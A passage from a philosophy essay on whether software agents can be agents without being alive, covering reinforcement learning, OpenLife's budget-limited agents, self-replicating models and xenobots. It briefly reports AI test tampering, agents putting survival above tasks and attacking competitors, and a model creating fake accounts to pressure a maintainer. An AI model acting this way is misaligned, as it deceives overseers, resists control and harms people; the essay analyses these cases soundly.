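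The evidence since then counts heavily against a plateau. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 this was about an hour. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and on METR's largely software-based tasks the length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

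These results also bear on Barandiaran and Almendros's worry that errors accumulate when a system runs unsupervised. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time and never corrects a mistake will complete a 50-step task without error only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Systems that finish day-long tasks half the time must either make far fewer errors or catch many of them. They must also pick out the few files and facts that matter from the many that don't. That is progress on the frame problem as engineers understand it, whether or not we call it relevance realisation.

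METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, which are more like chess than life in a forest, although METR also reports improvement on tasks that are hard to score. We therefore learn less from the figure about whether a model can judge what is worth doing, which Jaeger thinks present machines cannot do.

Mathematics is the clearest test. Jaeger expected algorithms to outdo people at long proofs, which he regards as well-defined problems. Roli and colleagues went further and argued that mathematical research depends on insight, which "is not algorithmic". They quoted Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, describing research as stumbling through a series of dark rooms and finding the light switch in each, and they counted every move to a new room as an insight.

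In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Either such inventions don't require the kind of insight Roli and colleagues had in mind, or an algorithm can have it. Either way, they were wrong about what algorithms can do in mathematics.

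This evidence weakens the third premise as a prediction about what programs will be unable to do. It also weakens the assumption that general intelligence requires biological agency. Jaeger can call all of it mimicry, but if mimicry can include inventing a new construction, the label no longer helps us predict what programs can do. The evidence doesn't affect the first two premises, because the system that proved the conjecture didn't build its own hardware, its existence didn't depend on finding a proof, and people chose the problem.

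The distinction affects how dangerous we think AI might be. Jaeger infers that an AI running free of human control is extremely unlikely, partly because he expects algorithms to keep relying on people to mediate their effects on the world. Noble and Noble likewise say that intelligence alone poses no real threat to humanity, and that the danger lies in creating artificial agents. Soto and Sonnenschein doubt that machines will ever be agents, but they still want regulation because people can design and use AI in harmful ways. A program can do great damage by skilfully pursuing a derived goal, even if it has no goals of its own.

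## Why do others hold that an artificial agent need not be alive?

A program can pursue a goal skilfully even though nothing happens to it if it fails. People who discuss whether such a program is an agent often run together three claims about what agency requires:

1. Agency requires biological life.
2. Agency requires self-maintenance, but not necessarily the biological kind.
3. Agency requires neither.

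Soto and Sonnenschein hold the first claim, and treat agency as a major difference between living and inert things. Tomczyk and Barandiaran and colleagues hold the second, and Jaeger's main argument also relies on self-maintenance. The formal behavioural definitions fit the third claim, since they don't depend on how a system maintains itself.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that present AI systems are agents for a different reason. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, they argue that these systems lack even basic agency because people set their objectives in advance, but they leave open whether future systems could have it. However, their example of a basic agent is a bacterium. If a cell whose swimming follows a fixed rule can be an agent, a preset objective can't be enough to disqualify a machine.

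### Learning what an action leads to

Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) gives the most exact version of the third claim. He starts from Dretske's theory that action requires learning. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets is acting if it learned to do so partly because a state of its visual system correlates with the presence of red pellets. A thermostat also responds selectively to its surroundings, but on this theory it isn't acting, because it didn't learn to respond that way.

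Butlin thinks this theory counts too many things as agents. AlexNet, a program from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it labels a picture, receives the correct label, and adjusts its connections to reduce the error. It learns to answer "panda" because one of its internal patterns correlates with pictures of pandas, so it meets Dretske's conditions. Yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal, although it has a function, as a heart does.

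AlexNet learned by *supervised learning*, in which the feedback gives the right answer and the system's output has no effect on what it sees next. In *reinforcement learning*, the feedback is a reward and a new situation, and the new situation depends partly on what the system just did. The system therefore has to learn which actions will put it in a position to earn more later. One common method, Q-learning, calculates an error after each action:

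error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the system's estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. R is the reward it has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The number γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The system then adjusts Q(s, a) to reduce the error.

Suppose a player can pick up a coin, which earns 1 point and ends the round, or a key, which earns nothing but opens a chest worth 10. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment removes half the error. The first time the player takes the key and opens the chest, the estimate for opening the chest rises to 5, while the estimate for taking the key stays at 0. The second time, taking the key gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25, which is already more than the coin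 is worth. The player now takes the key because it opens the chest. Holland's bucket brigade passes credit backwards in much the same way.

Butlin holds that AlexNet lacks this sensitivity to what an output makes possible. Butlin counts something as an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to *instrumental value*. A process with this sensitivity uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function is to bring about more of a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode. A robot programmed to take the shortest route through a maze doesn't qualify, because it hasn't learned the route. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best usually doesn't qualify either, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next.

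*E. coli* also seems not to qualify as an agent, because natural selection shaped its swimming and the individual cell doesn't learn in this way. Butlin leaves biological cases for later work, but says it would count in favour of the account if most animals were agents and most other organisms were not.

On this account, whether a system is an agent depends on its history. A program that can no longer learn is still an agent if past learning of the right kind explains what it does. But Butlin says that if engineers used supervised learning to train a second program to copy the first one's choices, the copy would not be an agent, however closely it matched.

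Whether a current software agent meets Butlin's criterion depends on how developers trained its language model. A model that has only learned to predict text is not an agent, because its predictions in training never affected the text it saw next. Running this model in a loop makes its outputs affect its inputs, but it hasn't learned to exploit that. Many developers now add reinforcement learning, which Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, calls the basis for agency in artificial systems. Suppose the model runs fifty commands to fix a faulty program, and developers reward it if the program then passes its tests. Listing the files earns no reward by itself, but the model learns to do it because it helps later, just as the player learns to take the key, so this software agent meets the criterion.

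A chatbot that has learned only from people's ratings of single replies is harder to classify. If we count each word as an output, early words affect later inputs, and training can favour them for that effect. If we count the whole reply as one output, no input follows it, and the chatbot is more like the program choosing slot machines. So whether a system meets the criterion can depend on how we divide up what it does.

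### Profiles, choices and thresholds

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* replaces the single dividing line with five dimensions. The table's entries for the bacterium and the chatbot follow Dung's remarks, and the last column applies the same dimensions to a software agent trained by reinforcement learning.

| Dimension | Bacterium | Chatbot without tools | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
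| *Goal-directedness*: seeks certain states in many situations | Minimal | Yes, if only accurate prediction of text | Yes, completing its task |
| *Autonomy*: starts its own activity and relies on what it has learned | Starts by itself but learns little | Waits for each prompt | Needs a task, then may run for hours |
| *Efficacy*: affects the world without someone else's help | Yes | No, it only produces text for people to act on | Yes, mainly through other software |
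| *Planning*: has learned to do things for the sake of later results | No | Limited, especially from one conversation to the next | Yes |
| *Intentionality*: has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons | No | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Dung considers goal-directedness necessary for the other four dimensions of agency, so anything without it is not an agent. A pocket calculator is not an agent because it does not keep seeking out any particular state. It may make no sense to ask which of two agents is more of an agent. For example, the bacterium is better than the software agent at starting its own activity but far worse at planning.

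This is a useful way to compare systems, but it gives someone who holds the first claim little reason to change their mind. Dung assumes from the start that artificial agents are conceptually possible, on the grounds that an account that ruled them out couldn't describe how AI systems differ in agency. Dung also argues that denying agency to an AI system behaviourally and functionally identical to a human would be implausible. A defender of the second claim can reply that such a system would have to maintain itself, because humans do.

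The philosopher Christian List bases his account on how we can best explain a system's behaviour. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) sets three conditions for being free in an undemanding sense. The system must act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives to choose from, and those states must make the difference to what it does. The conditions also serve as an account of a choice-making agent.

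We can test the third condition on a software agent looking for a cheap flight. Suppose it searches a second website, apparently because its record shows no seats on the first. If we change the record to show a cheap seat on the first site, the agent should stop searching. If we restore the original entry but change irrelevant details, such as the order of earlier messages, it should search the second site again. If it does both, its "belief" about the first site makes the difference to what it does.

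List argues that a program can have alternatives even though its exact state determines its next step, because alternatives depend on the level of description. Many exact states of a computer fit the description "it wants a cheap flight and has found none", and they may lead to different next steps. More than one step is therefore possible at the level at which we describe beliefs and goals.

List avoids counting everything as an agent by requiring that we can explain a system better by talking about its choices than we could otherwise. A thermostat fails this test, and so does a simple chess computer, because we can describe it as a fixed rule that assigns a move to each position. But List also suggests that a system may pass because it is too complex for any other explanation to be practical. If researchers later worked out exactly how such a system operated, it would be odd to say it had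 stopped being an agent. List can answer that a good explanation is only evidence of agency. And even if we knew every detail of a voter's brain, it wouldn't be wrong to say that the voter's arm went up because of an intention to vote.

Another objection is that AI systems act only when somebody prompts them. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. The comparison is imperfect, since an animal wakes by itself, but it shows that something can be an agent without always being active.

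*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) defends a stricter version of the third claim, which sets a threshold for agency. What an agent does must depend on its environment, on a repertoire of abilities that it can extend, and on an *accessible history*, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Its actions must in turn change all three, and it must be able to form new goals while pursuing existing ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack open food with a stone may then try cracking other objects.

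Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply this to two systems. Coscientist, a language model with access to the web and laboratory equipment, can plan and carry out a chemical reaction, but it starts afresh after each experiment and can't add to its tools. The other is a simulated town whose characters each have a memory that a language model uses to plan their day. When one character invited others to a Valentine's party, those who accepted changed their plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think one could call these characters genuine agents within the simulation, and that a system combining their memories with an extendable set of tools would be a serious candidate for real-world agency.

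Some current software agents come close to this combination. They keep notes from one task to the next and write programs they can reuse. It is less clear whether they form new goals or only new steps towards the goal they were given. A single-celled organism falls below the threshold because its responses seem to depend on what kind of organism it is, not on its individual experience. This account therefore nearly reverses the biological one, since it excludes single-celled organisms and might include some software agents.

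### A patient on life support

The second claim faces a possible counterexample. Suppose a patient's heart, lungs, kidneys and gut have stopped working. Machines pump and clean the patient's blood and supply oxygen, nutrients and hormones, and technicians maintain the machines. The patient can still move one hand, and uses it to write letters, sell a house and change a will. Nearly everyone would say this person acts. Dung discusses a similar real case, people with locked-in syndrome who can communicate only with their eyes, and counts them as agents who lack efficacy.

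The patient is alive, so the case isn't a counterexample to the first claim. But the 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues requires that an agent's modulation of its surroundings help maintain some of the processes that constitute it, and selling a house doesn't help keep the patient's blood circulating.

A defender can point out that the machines haven't taken over everything, because the patient's brain cells still build their own proteins and membranes. But the brain cells of someone in a deep coma do this too, and that person doesn't act. The defender might add that the patient can help to stay alive by asking a nurse to adjust a machine. Yet even if the machines adjusted themselves and nobody would change them at the patient's request, the patient could still act in other ways, such as by selling a house.

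A better reply is that the patient's goals grew out of self-maintenance. The patient came to care about houses and relatives over years of breathing, eating and avoiding danger, and the machines only prolong an agency that began without them. A software agent has no history of maintaining itself.

The defender can extend this reply to a patient who takes up chess after the machines are installed, by saying that the new interest grew out of earlier ones. But suppose the patient has depended on the machines since birth and has still learned to write and make decisions. This person has never kept their own body going in the usual way, so the defender would have to appeal to ancestors who did. If a goal can count because it derives from other individuals who did this, a software agent's goals might count too, since they come from people who maintain themselves. The defender could insist that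 only biological descent counts, but that would make the second claim nearly the same as the first.

Lightning could also produce an exact copy of the patient, already attached to the machines. Butlin accepts that a person who appeared by chance in this way would not immediately be an agent, since agency requires a history of learning. Organisational theorists can't say this as easily, because they rejected the selected-effects theory of function partly on the grounds that an organism's history doesn't show what its parts do for it now. If they base the patient's agency on history, they give up one of their main reasons for preferring their own theory.

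They could still say that the patient's habits maintain themselves. This may save the second claim but makes it much weaker, because repeating a pattern of activity is far easier than rebuilding a body. It is also hard to see which habit the patient maintains by selling a house once.

The case is a good reason to think that an agent needn't maintain its own body. It doesn't show that a software agent is an agent, because the patient is conscious and cares what happens to the house, and that may be why the patient's movements are actions. Dung and List both define agency without consciousness, Dung partly because consciousness is hard to investigate and List because he prefers definitions with few built-in assumptions. These are reasons to treat agency and consciousness as separate questions, but they don't prove that agency is possible without consciousness.

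### Looking inside and watching from outside

Philosophers usually ask which of a person's movements are actions, taking for granted that the person is an agent. With a machine, we first have to ask whether it can act at all. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong (2025) distinguishes two ways of finding out.

Researchers who take an *architectural* approach start from clear cases of agents, ask what internal organisation makes them agents, and look for the same organisation elsewhere. Theories that require reason, a central nervous system or self-maintenance all take this approach, despite their other disagreements. Researchers who take a *behavioural* approach observe what a system does and ask whether it makes sense only as an agent.

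According to Wong, the architectural approach risks excluding agents merely because they are built differently from familiar ones. The behavioural approach risks counting too many things as agents, since people readily attribute agency even to moving geometric shapes. It also leaves the attribution without a basis, because we would no longer judge a convincing system to be an agent if we looked inside and found nothing that could plausibly support agency.

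Wong therefore wants to use both approaches, and tries them on ChatGPT. In one set of conversation tests, people judged the model GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real humans. Its training included reinforcement learning, which counts in its favour on Butlin's account. But Wong cited language models' weak results on puzzles that require abstract reasoning. In people, broad abilities depend on narrower ones like this, so it was unclear what ChatGPT's broad abilities depended on. AI systems have since become much better at abstract reasoning, so this evidence is out of date, but Wong's question about what inside the system supports its abilities is still a good one.

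Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper since updated, describe an architecture that living things and machines could share. It has seven capacities:

- representing the surroundings, the system's own state and the available behaviours
- having goals
- assigning expected values to those behaviours
- choosing between them
- planning and monitoring its own progress
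- learning when results differ from expectations
- doing all this more or less without outside control

A system can have each capacity to a greater or lesser degree. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn a map of a room and start up when it detects dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that both are limited agents, unlike a grain of sand, which moves only where the current takes it. They acknowledge that people still set most of the goals of AI systems. For instance, a passenger chooses a driverless taxi's destination, and the taxi works out the route. But Chai and Railton regard this reliance on people as a limit of present systems, not as part of what agency is.

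### One kind or several?

Chai and Railton call their seven capacities a "functional kind" because together they let a system pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) uses the phrase more narrowly, identifying agency with one essential property, the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways. Living and artificial systems can both have this property. *E. coli* apparently lacks it. The player who has learned only that taking the key is worth 2.25 also lacks it, because that number doesn't represent the chest.

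Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, assumes instead that agency takes a range of forms. Systems like this player have minimal agency, while those that use a model of their environment to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. The two accounts could agree about everything the player does and how it learned to do it, and differ only over whether to call it an agent, so the disagreement looks purely verbal.

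In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) reports on a 2026 symposium in Montreal and likewise describes the concept as plural and dependent on context, with a real tension between how computer scientists and philosophers use the word. A pluralist can say that a bacterium is one kind of agent and a software agent another. We can find out whether any disagreement remains by dropping the word "agent" and seeing what people still dispute.

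Much of the dispute over software agents then disappears, because defenders of all three claims can accept that such a program learns from results, makes plans and changes what it will encounter next, and that people build and power the computer it runs on.

The biological account and Butlin's still disagree about whose goals the program has. On the biological account, its goals are derived, because nothing in its own organisation depends on achieving them. On Butlin's account, its history of learning gives it a standard of its own, which may differ from the one its developers intended. Suppose they reward a program for passing tests because they want working code, and it learns to tamper with the tests. It fails by their standard but succeeds by the one its training gave it. Calling its goal "derived" hides this difference, although the program would lose nothing it needs to survive if it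 stopped tampering.

The disagreement is also practical. As van Lier and Muñoz-Gil observe, we rely on machines but trust agents, and people who regard a program as an agent may supervise it less. But a program could meet every condition for agency in this section and still be untrustworthy, so calling it an agent is by itself a poor reason to relax supervision.

The two kinds of agent should also behave differently under threat. We can expect an agent that acts to maintain itself to change its behaviour when it runs short of something it needs, whatever else it was doing. But we can expect a program that has only learned to earn rewards to respond to a failing power supply only if its training or task gives it a reason to, for instance because it can't finish the task without power.

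## How far have machines come towards maintaining themselves?

Engineers have built machines that respond to threats to their own stability since at least 1948, when the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby finished the homeostat. It had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet moved by currents from the other units. If a magnet swung outside set limits, a switch changed that unit's connections at random and kept changing them until the magnets settled near the centre. Each switch had 25 positions, so the machine could search 390,625 (25⁴) combinations.

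Ashby's homeostat detected a drift out of bounds and reorganised itself to counteract it, which resembles adaptivity. But failure would not have harmed the machine, even if a magnet had stayed stuck at the end of its range for a week.

### Giving a robot needs

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots with vulnerable bodies that the robots would have to monitor and protect. The bodies would be soft and full of sensors.

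Programmers can give a robot needs by changing how it earns rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward comes from the surroundings. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, the learner is rewarded for bringing its internal state closer to a set point. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) gives the formula

r<sub>t+1</sub> = β(D<sub>t</sub> − D<sub>t+1</sub>)

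Here D is the *drive*, which can be the distance between the internal state and the set point, and β is a constant. Suppose β is 1, the set point for energy is 10, and a meal adds 3. If a robot with an energy level of 4 eats a meal, its drive falls from 6 to 3, so it earns a reward of 3. If a robot with a level of 9 eats one, it overshoots to 12 and its drive rises from 1 to 2, so its reward is −1. The reward for eating thus depends on the robot's energy level, and nobody has to write a rule about when to stop. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that animals learn complex survival strategies in much this way.

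*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) adds that the learner's body should be *vulnerable*, meaning that its internal state affects how well it can regulate that state: "it gets harder to take care of oneself as one falls apart". Egbert's model of a cell had this feature, unlike Holland's reservoirs. In a simulation, though, the programmer adds vulnerability as another rule.

The programmer also decides how much the needs matter. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) lists internal variables that a programmer might choose, such as energy, heat, motor strain and even uncertainty. A number, λ, sets how much weight the robot gives to regulating these variables relative to its task. If the programmer sets λ to 0, the robot ignores its own condition.

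A physical robot is vulnerable in a way that doesn't depend on its program, since an overheated motor may fail whatever the value of λ. Such a robot can detect and counteract a threat to its own functioning, so it has a form of adaptivity. But cooling a motor only preserves the one a factory made and doesn't produce a new one.

### Robots that take in parts

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, tried to build robots that can grow and replace their own parts. They set two conditions for calling this a metabolism: the robot must grow on its own or with help only from robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy and robot parts from outside.

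The robots are built from Truss Links, motorised bars with their own batteries and a magnet at each end. Each bar weighs 280 grams and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. A single bar can only crawl back and forth. In the main experiment, six bars joined to make a triangle and a three-pointed star, which combined into a flat shape and then folded up into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it 66.5% faster down a 10-degree slope. Its steps became shorter, but it took one every 16 seconds instead of every 36.

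A robot of this kind also replaced a part. Its bars are programmed to shut down and let go when their batteries run low. The experimenters triggered this routine in the walking stick, which fell off and rolled away. The tetrahedron then took up a spare bar in its place.

However, a person at a keyboard controlled all the physical robots. Folding up the tetrahedron was so difficult that the team adjusted the course over 37 attempts while the operator learned to do it. Wyder and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations in which the bars received random commands for 20 minutes. The flat six-bar shape formed in 44.3% of them, but the tetrahedron never did.

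Even with a good automatic controller, these robots would not meet Kant's second requirement, that the parts of a whole produce one another. A cell breaks food down and builds its own components from the pieces, whereas the bars come finished from a workshop and cannot make one another. A bar also lasts as well on its own as it does in a tetrahedron. "Metabolism" therefore overstates what the robots do, which is closer to installing ready-made parts. This ability could still be very useful. Wyder and colleagues think human engineers will be unable to maintain the growing number of robots, so robots will have to maintain one another.

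### Machines made of living cells

Xenobots are tiny clumps of cells from embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*, so their parts do produce and maintain one another. Sam Kriegman, one of their makers, explains in *Biological Robots* that the team used computer simulations to find shapes likely to do something interesting, such as move forward, and then sculpted frog tissue to match. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* describes how frog skin cells with an unaltered genome can also form a moving xenobot by themselves, without being sculpted.

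Xenobots heal well. In an experiment reported in *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*, researchers cut them about halfway through with a scalpel. The wounds closed within 15 minutes and none died. According to *Mind the matter*, xenobots can also turn loose stem cells they encounter into new xenobots with similar form and abilities. Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues (2025), in *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots*, found self-healing in similar constructs grown from the airway cells of adult humans, so the ability isn't unique to frog embryos.

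These cases are good evidence that something can be both designed and self-maintaining. They are much weaker evidence that metal and software could maintain themselves, because the frog cells could already keep themselves alive and the engineers only rearranged them. The makers disagree about what they have made. Douglas Blackiston avoids the word "xenobot" because it isn't a technical term, while Michael Levin calls a xenobot a proto-organism.

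Xenobots are also doubtful agents, even though they are alive. The 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues requires an agent to change its interaction with its surroundings in a way that helps maintain the agent. A xenobot has no mouth or gut, and in plain water its swimming uses energy without bringing any in. Its cells do seem to regulate their own chemistry. *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality* found increased activity in genes for making glucose from other substances, and suggests that xenobots may be falling back on an ancient way to meet their energy needs, perhaps because they have little yolk. But that change happens inside the cells, so in Moreno's terms it is constitutive and not interactive.

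### Living on a budget

A software agent has no body to repair, but running it costs money. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) used this cost to give six language-model agents a kind of metabolism. Every call to the language model reduced an agent's budget, and running out of money counted as death. The agents had long-term memories, internet access and a way to receive payments, but no assigned task. People created accounts for them and repaired faults.

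None of the agents could support itself. They started with a balance of $600 and didn't earn enough to keep going, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger bought a book of essays by an agent called sami for $5, a third of one day's allowance. This was the first income any agent had earned independently.

Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for this failure. Online services often require a phone number or a test meant to keep programs out. The agents were also much worse at finding problems whose solution would help them survive than at solving problems someone had set them. This fits Jaeger's view that judging what matters is harder for a program than carrying out a well-defined task, though it doesn't show that programs can't learn to make such judgments.

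The agents did sometimes adjust how they spent their resources. At first a timer woke sami every five minutes, and most of its daily budget went on waking up at night only to go back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

OpenLife comes closest to self-production when its agents rewrite their own instructions. Each agent keeps files that describe who it is and how it should act. The system gives these files to the language model whenever the agent wakes, and the agent then revises them. Its activity therefore helps produce the instructions that guide what it does later, a little like a habit that renews itself. But the files don't decay if the agent stops revising them, and the agent doesn't make the language model or the servers. Masumori and colleagues say that they don't claim closure or autopoiesis.

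### Reproduction without self-maintenance

Living things also persist by reproducing. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) asks whether language models could count as alive and compares them with five kinds of definition of life.

On a thermodynamic definition, life maintains its order by consuming energy. Hintze considers language models not so different from organisms in this respect, because training uses electricity to create order in the model. But once trained, the model keeps that order without consuming energy. Hintze also thinks that language models come close to being autopoietic, since they already write code and training data for other language models, although they don't build their own boundary. This also seems too generous, because helping to make a successor is different from rebuilding oneself, and people still supply the machines that do the training.

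In Hintze's experiments, very small language models met the Darwinian definition, which requires reproduction, inherited variation and differences in reproductive success. The models produced offspring that reproduced in turn and passed on their mutations. The traits that selection favoured improved over the generations, and the other traits drifted.

In one set of experiments, 12 populations lost the ability to mutate, so they copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. Hintze suspects that this kind of evolution may often limit itself. When a real language model with 0.6 billion parameters taught a copy, the copy beat chance on standard tests by only about a third as much as its parent did. Hintze concludes that large, capable models are not currently on a path to evolving this way.

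Hintze compares the replicating models to viruses, because their environment runs and trains them much as a virus relies on its host cell's machinery. If the comparison is right, the models could be alive in the Darwinian sense without being agents, just as viruses aren't agents according to Soto and Sonnenschein. A lineage can last for many generations even if none of its members does anything to maintain itself.

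### One agent or several?

The biological account requires an agent to be an individual, but it can be hard to say where a language-model agent begins and ends. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that any agent must meet four conditions: it must be distinguishable from its surroundings, remain the same agent within a session, remain the same agent from one session to the next, and have descriptions and actions that do not contradict one another.

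In their view, language models make all this difficult. A model keeps no record between calls, generates its words partly by chance, and may respond very differently when the wording of its input changes slightly. It also receives everything as text, including the description of the agent it is supposed to be. Developers can add a memory, but this only gives the model more text to process. If two agents used the same model and shared half their memories, or if one agent exchanged its memories for a different set, it would be unclear how many agents there were.

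People also change and contradict themselves, but Perrier and Bennett argue that a person remains the same individual however anyone describes them, and that a company's identity rests on stable legal practices. A language-model agent has no body and, so far, no legal identity to rely on.

Perrier and Bennett tested their ideas in *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The agents scored 0 for identifiability in all five experiments because they didn't reliably give the name and role assigned in their instructions. Perrier and Bennett acknowledge that a less strict measure might give a different result, and current models are far more capable. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether agents remember, act on, protect and restore an identity that people have given them. In its tests, models left out some parts of that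 identity, and their results depended on how the prompts were worded.

These are useful tests of reliability, but they don't measure individuality in the biological sense. A bacterium has that individuality because its own activity marks it off from its surroundings, even though it can't state its name and role. Some evidence in OpenLife is more relevant. Masumori and colleagues measured how easily they could tell the six agents apart by the content of what each agent wrote on its own initiative. The agents were hardly distinguishable in early April, became most distinct in mid-May, and stayed fairly distinct afterwards. They ran on four families of language model, which may explain some of the difference but doesn't obviously explain why it grew. In their conversations with others, however, the agents remained almost indistinguishable.

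### Told to survive or needing to?

The software on which OpenLife is based originally instructed agents not to pursue self-preservation. In late April, the researchers removed this instruction and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". The agents then sent many more messages that weren't replies. Masumori and colleagues think the new wording plausibly caused much of this increase, but they can't separate its effect from that of other changes they made.

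The timing suggests that the wording mattered more than the threat of running out of money. The agents were using up a limited budget before the change, yet they did little on their own initiative. When the allowance later removed the immediate threat, they sent fewer messages overall, but the share of spontaneous messages stayed high. This evidence is only suggestive, because the original ban may have suppressed a response to the threat.

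Whether a system tries to survive and whether it is precarious are separate questions, as our test cases show.

| | Runs down without its own activity | Lasts without its own activity |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts to preserve itself** | A bacterium that swims to the food it needs | A software agent told to preserve itself |
| **Does not act to preserve itself** | A candle flame | A thermostat |

A bacterium and a software agent may look alike while both are functioning well, but they differ most clearly in what happens to their parts when their activity stops. At ordinary temperatures, the bacterium soon begins to fall apart, whereas the software agent can resume from the same point when someone restarts it. The agent's hardware will eventually wear out, but it would do so even if the agent kept running.

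A shortage weakens a cell's ability to recover, but a software agent with one dollar left can write as well as it did with $600, until the money runs out and it stops. The agent may become more careful when it reads that its balance is low, but a false balance could have the same effect. *E. coli* can also be fooled, since it swims towards chemicals it can't use, but unlike the software agent, it grows weaker while it is being fooled.

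We could also test whether an instruction is responsible for an agent's efforts to survive by deleting the instruction, leaving the budget as it is, and seeing whether the efforts stop. If they continue, this wouldn't show that the agent is precarious, because it might have learned to act this way from human writing, which is full of characters who want to live. Masumori and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which language-model agents that were short of resources sometimes put their own survival ahead of their assigned tasks and attacked competitors. So a system may try to survive because it has been told to, because training has made it likely to, or because it must act to stay in existence, and more than one of these reasons could apply to the same system.

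### What turns on the answer?

Hossaini argues that intelligence alone doesn't motivate a system to do anything, and that the machine to fear is one that seeks energy and reproduces as organisms do, even if it isn't clever. Smallpox and zebra mussels have caused widespread harm without any plan. Hossaini points to a crude robot from 1998 whose simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, and warns that such a machine could spread like an invasive species if it could produce its own replacements.

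Hossaini also warns against confusing simulated traits with real drives, so an agent that has only been told to survive is not the main worry. Robots that depend on a workshop for every part aren't close to being a worry either. Hintze's small replicators are closer to it, because they need few resources and can evolve without being intelligent. Hintze recommends precautions for such experiments, since selection produced unexpected results even in a sealed test environment. But the replicators still depend on a computer that someone else maintains.

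The safeguards Hossaini proposes would need some refinement. A ban on machines that harvest energy from their surroundings would cover solar garden lamps, so it should apply only to machines that use the energy to rebuild or reproduce themselves. Energy audits might reveal machines drawing power without anyone's knowledge, but they would probably miss agents like those in OpenLife, which use commercial services and would look like any other customer.

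Jaeger, who thinks that no algorithm can be an agent, concludes that true artificial agency is not a realistic worry. Jaeger and Hossaini agree that real agency depends on self-maintenance, and differ mainly over whether machines are likely to achieve it. But systems with derived goals can also do harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported in October that during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

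How people can control a system that tries to survive depends on why it tries. If the cause is a sentence in its instructions, deleting the sentence may be enough. A tendency that comes from training may persist after the instructions change, so developers would have to train the model differently and check that the tendency had gone. A precarious machine would be harder to change, because neither instructions nor training would remove its needs. People could stop it by cutting off its supplies, but it would probably look for others.
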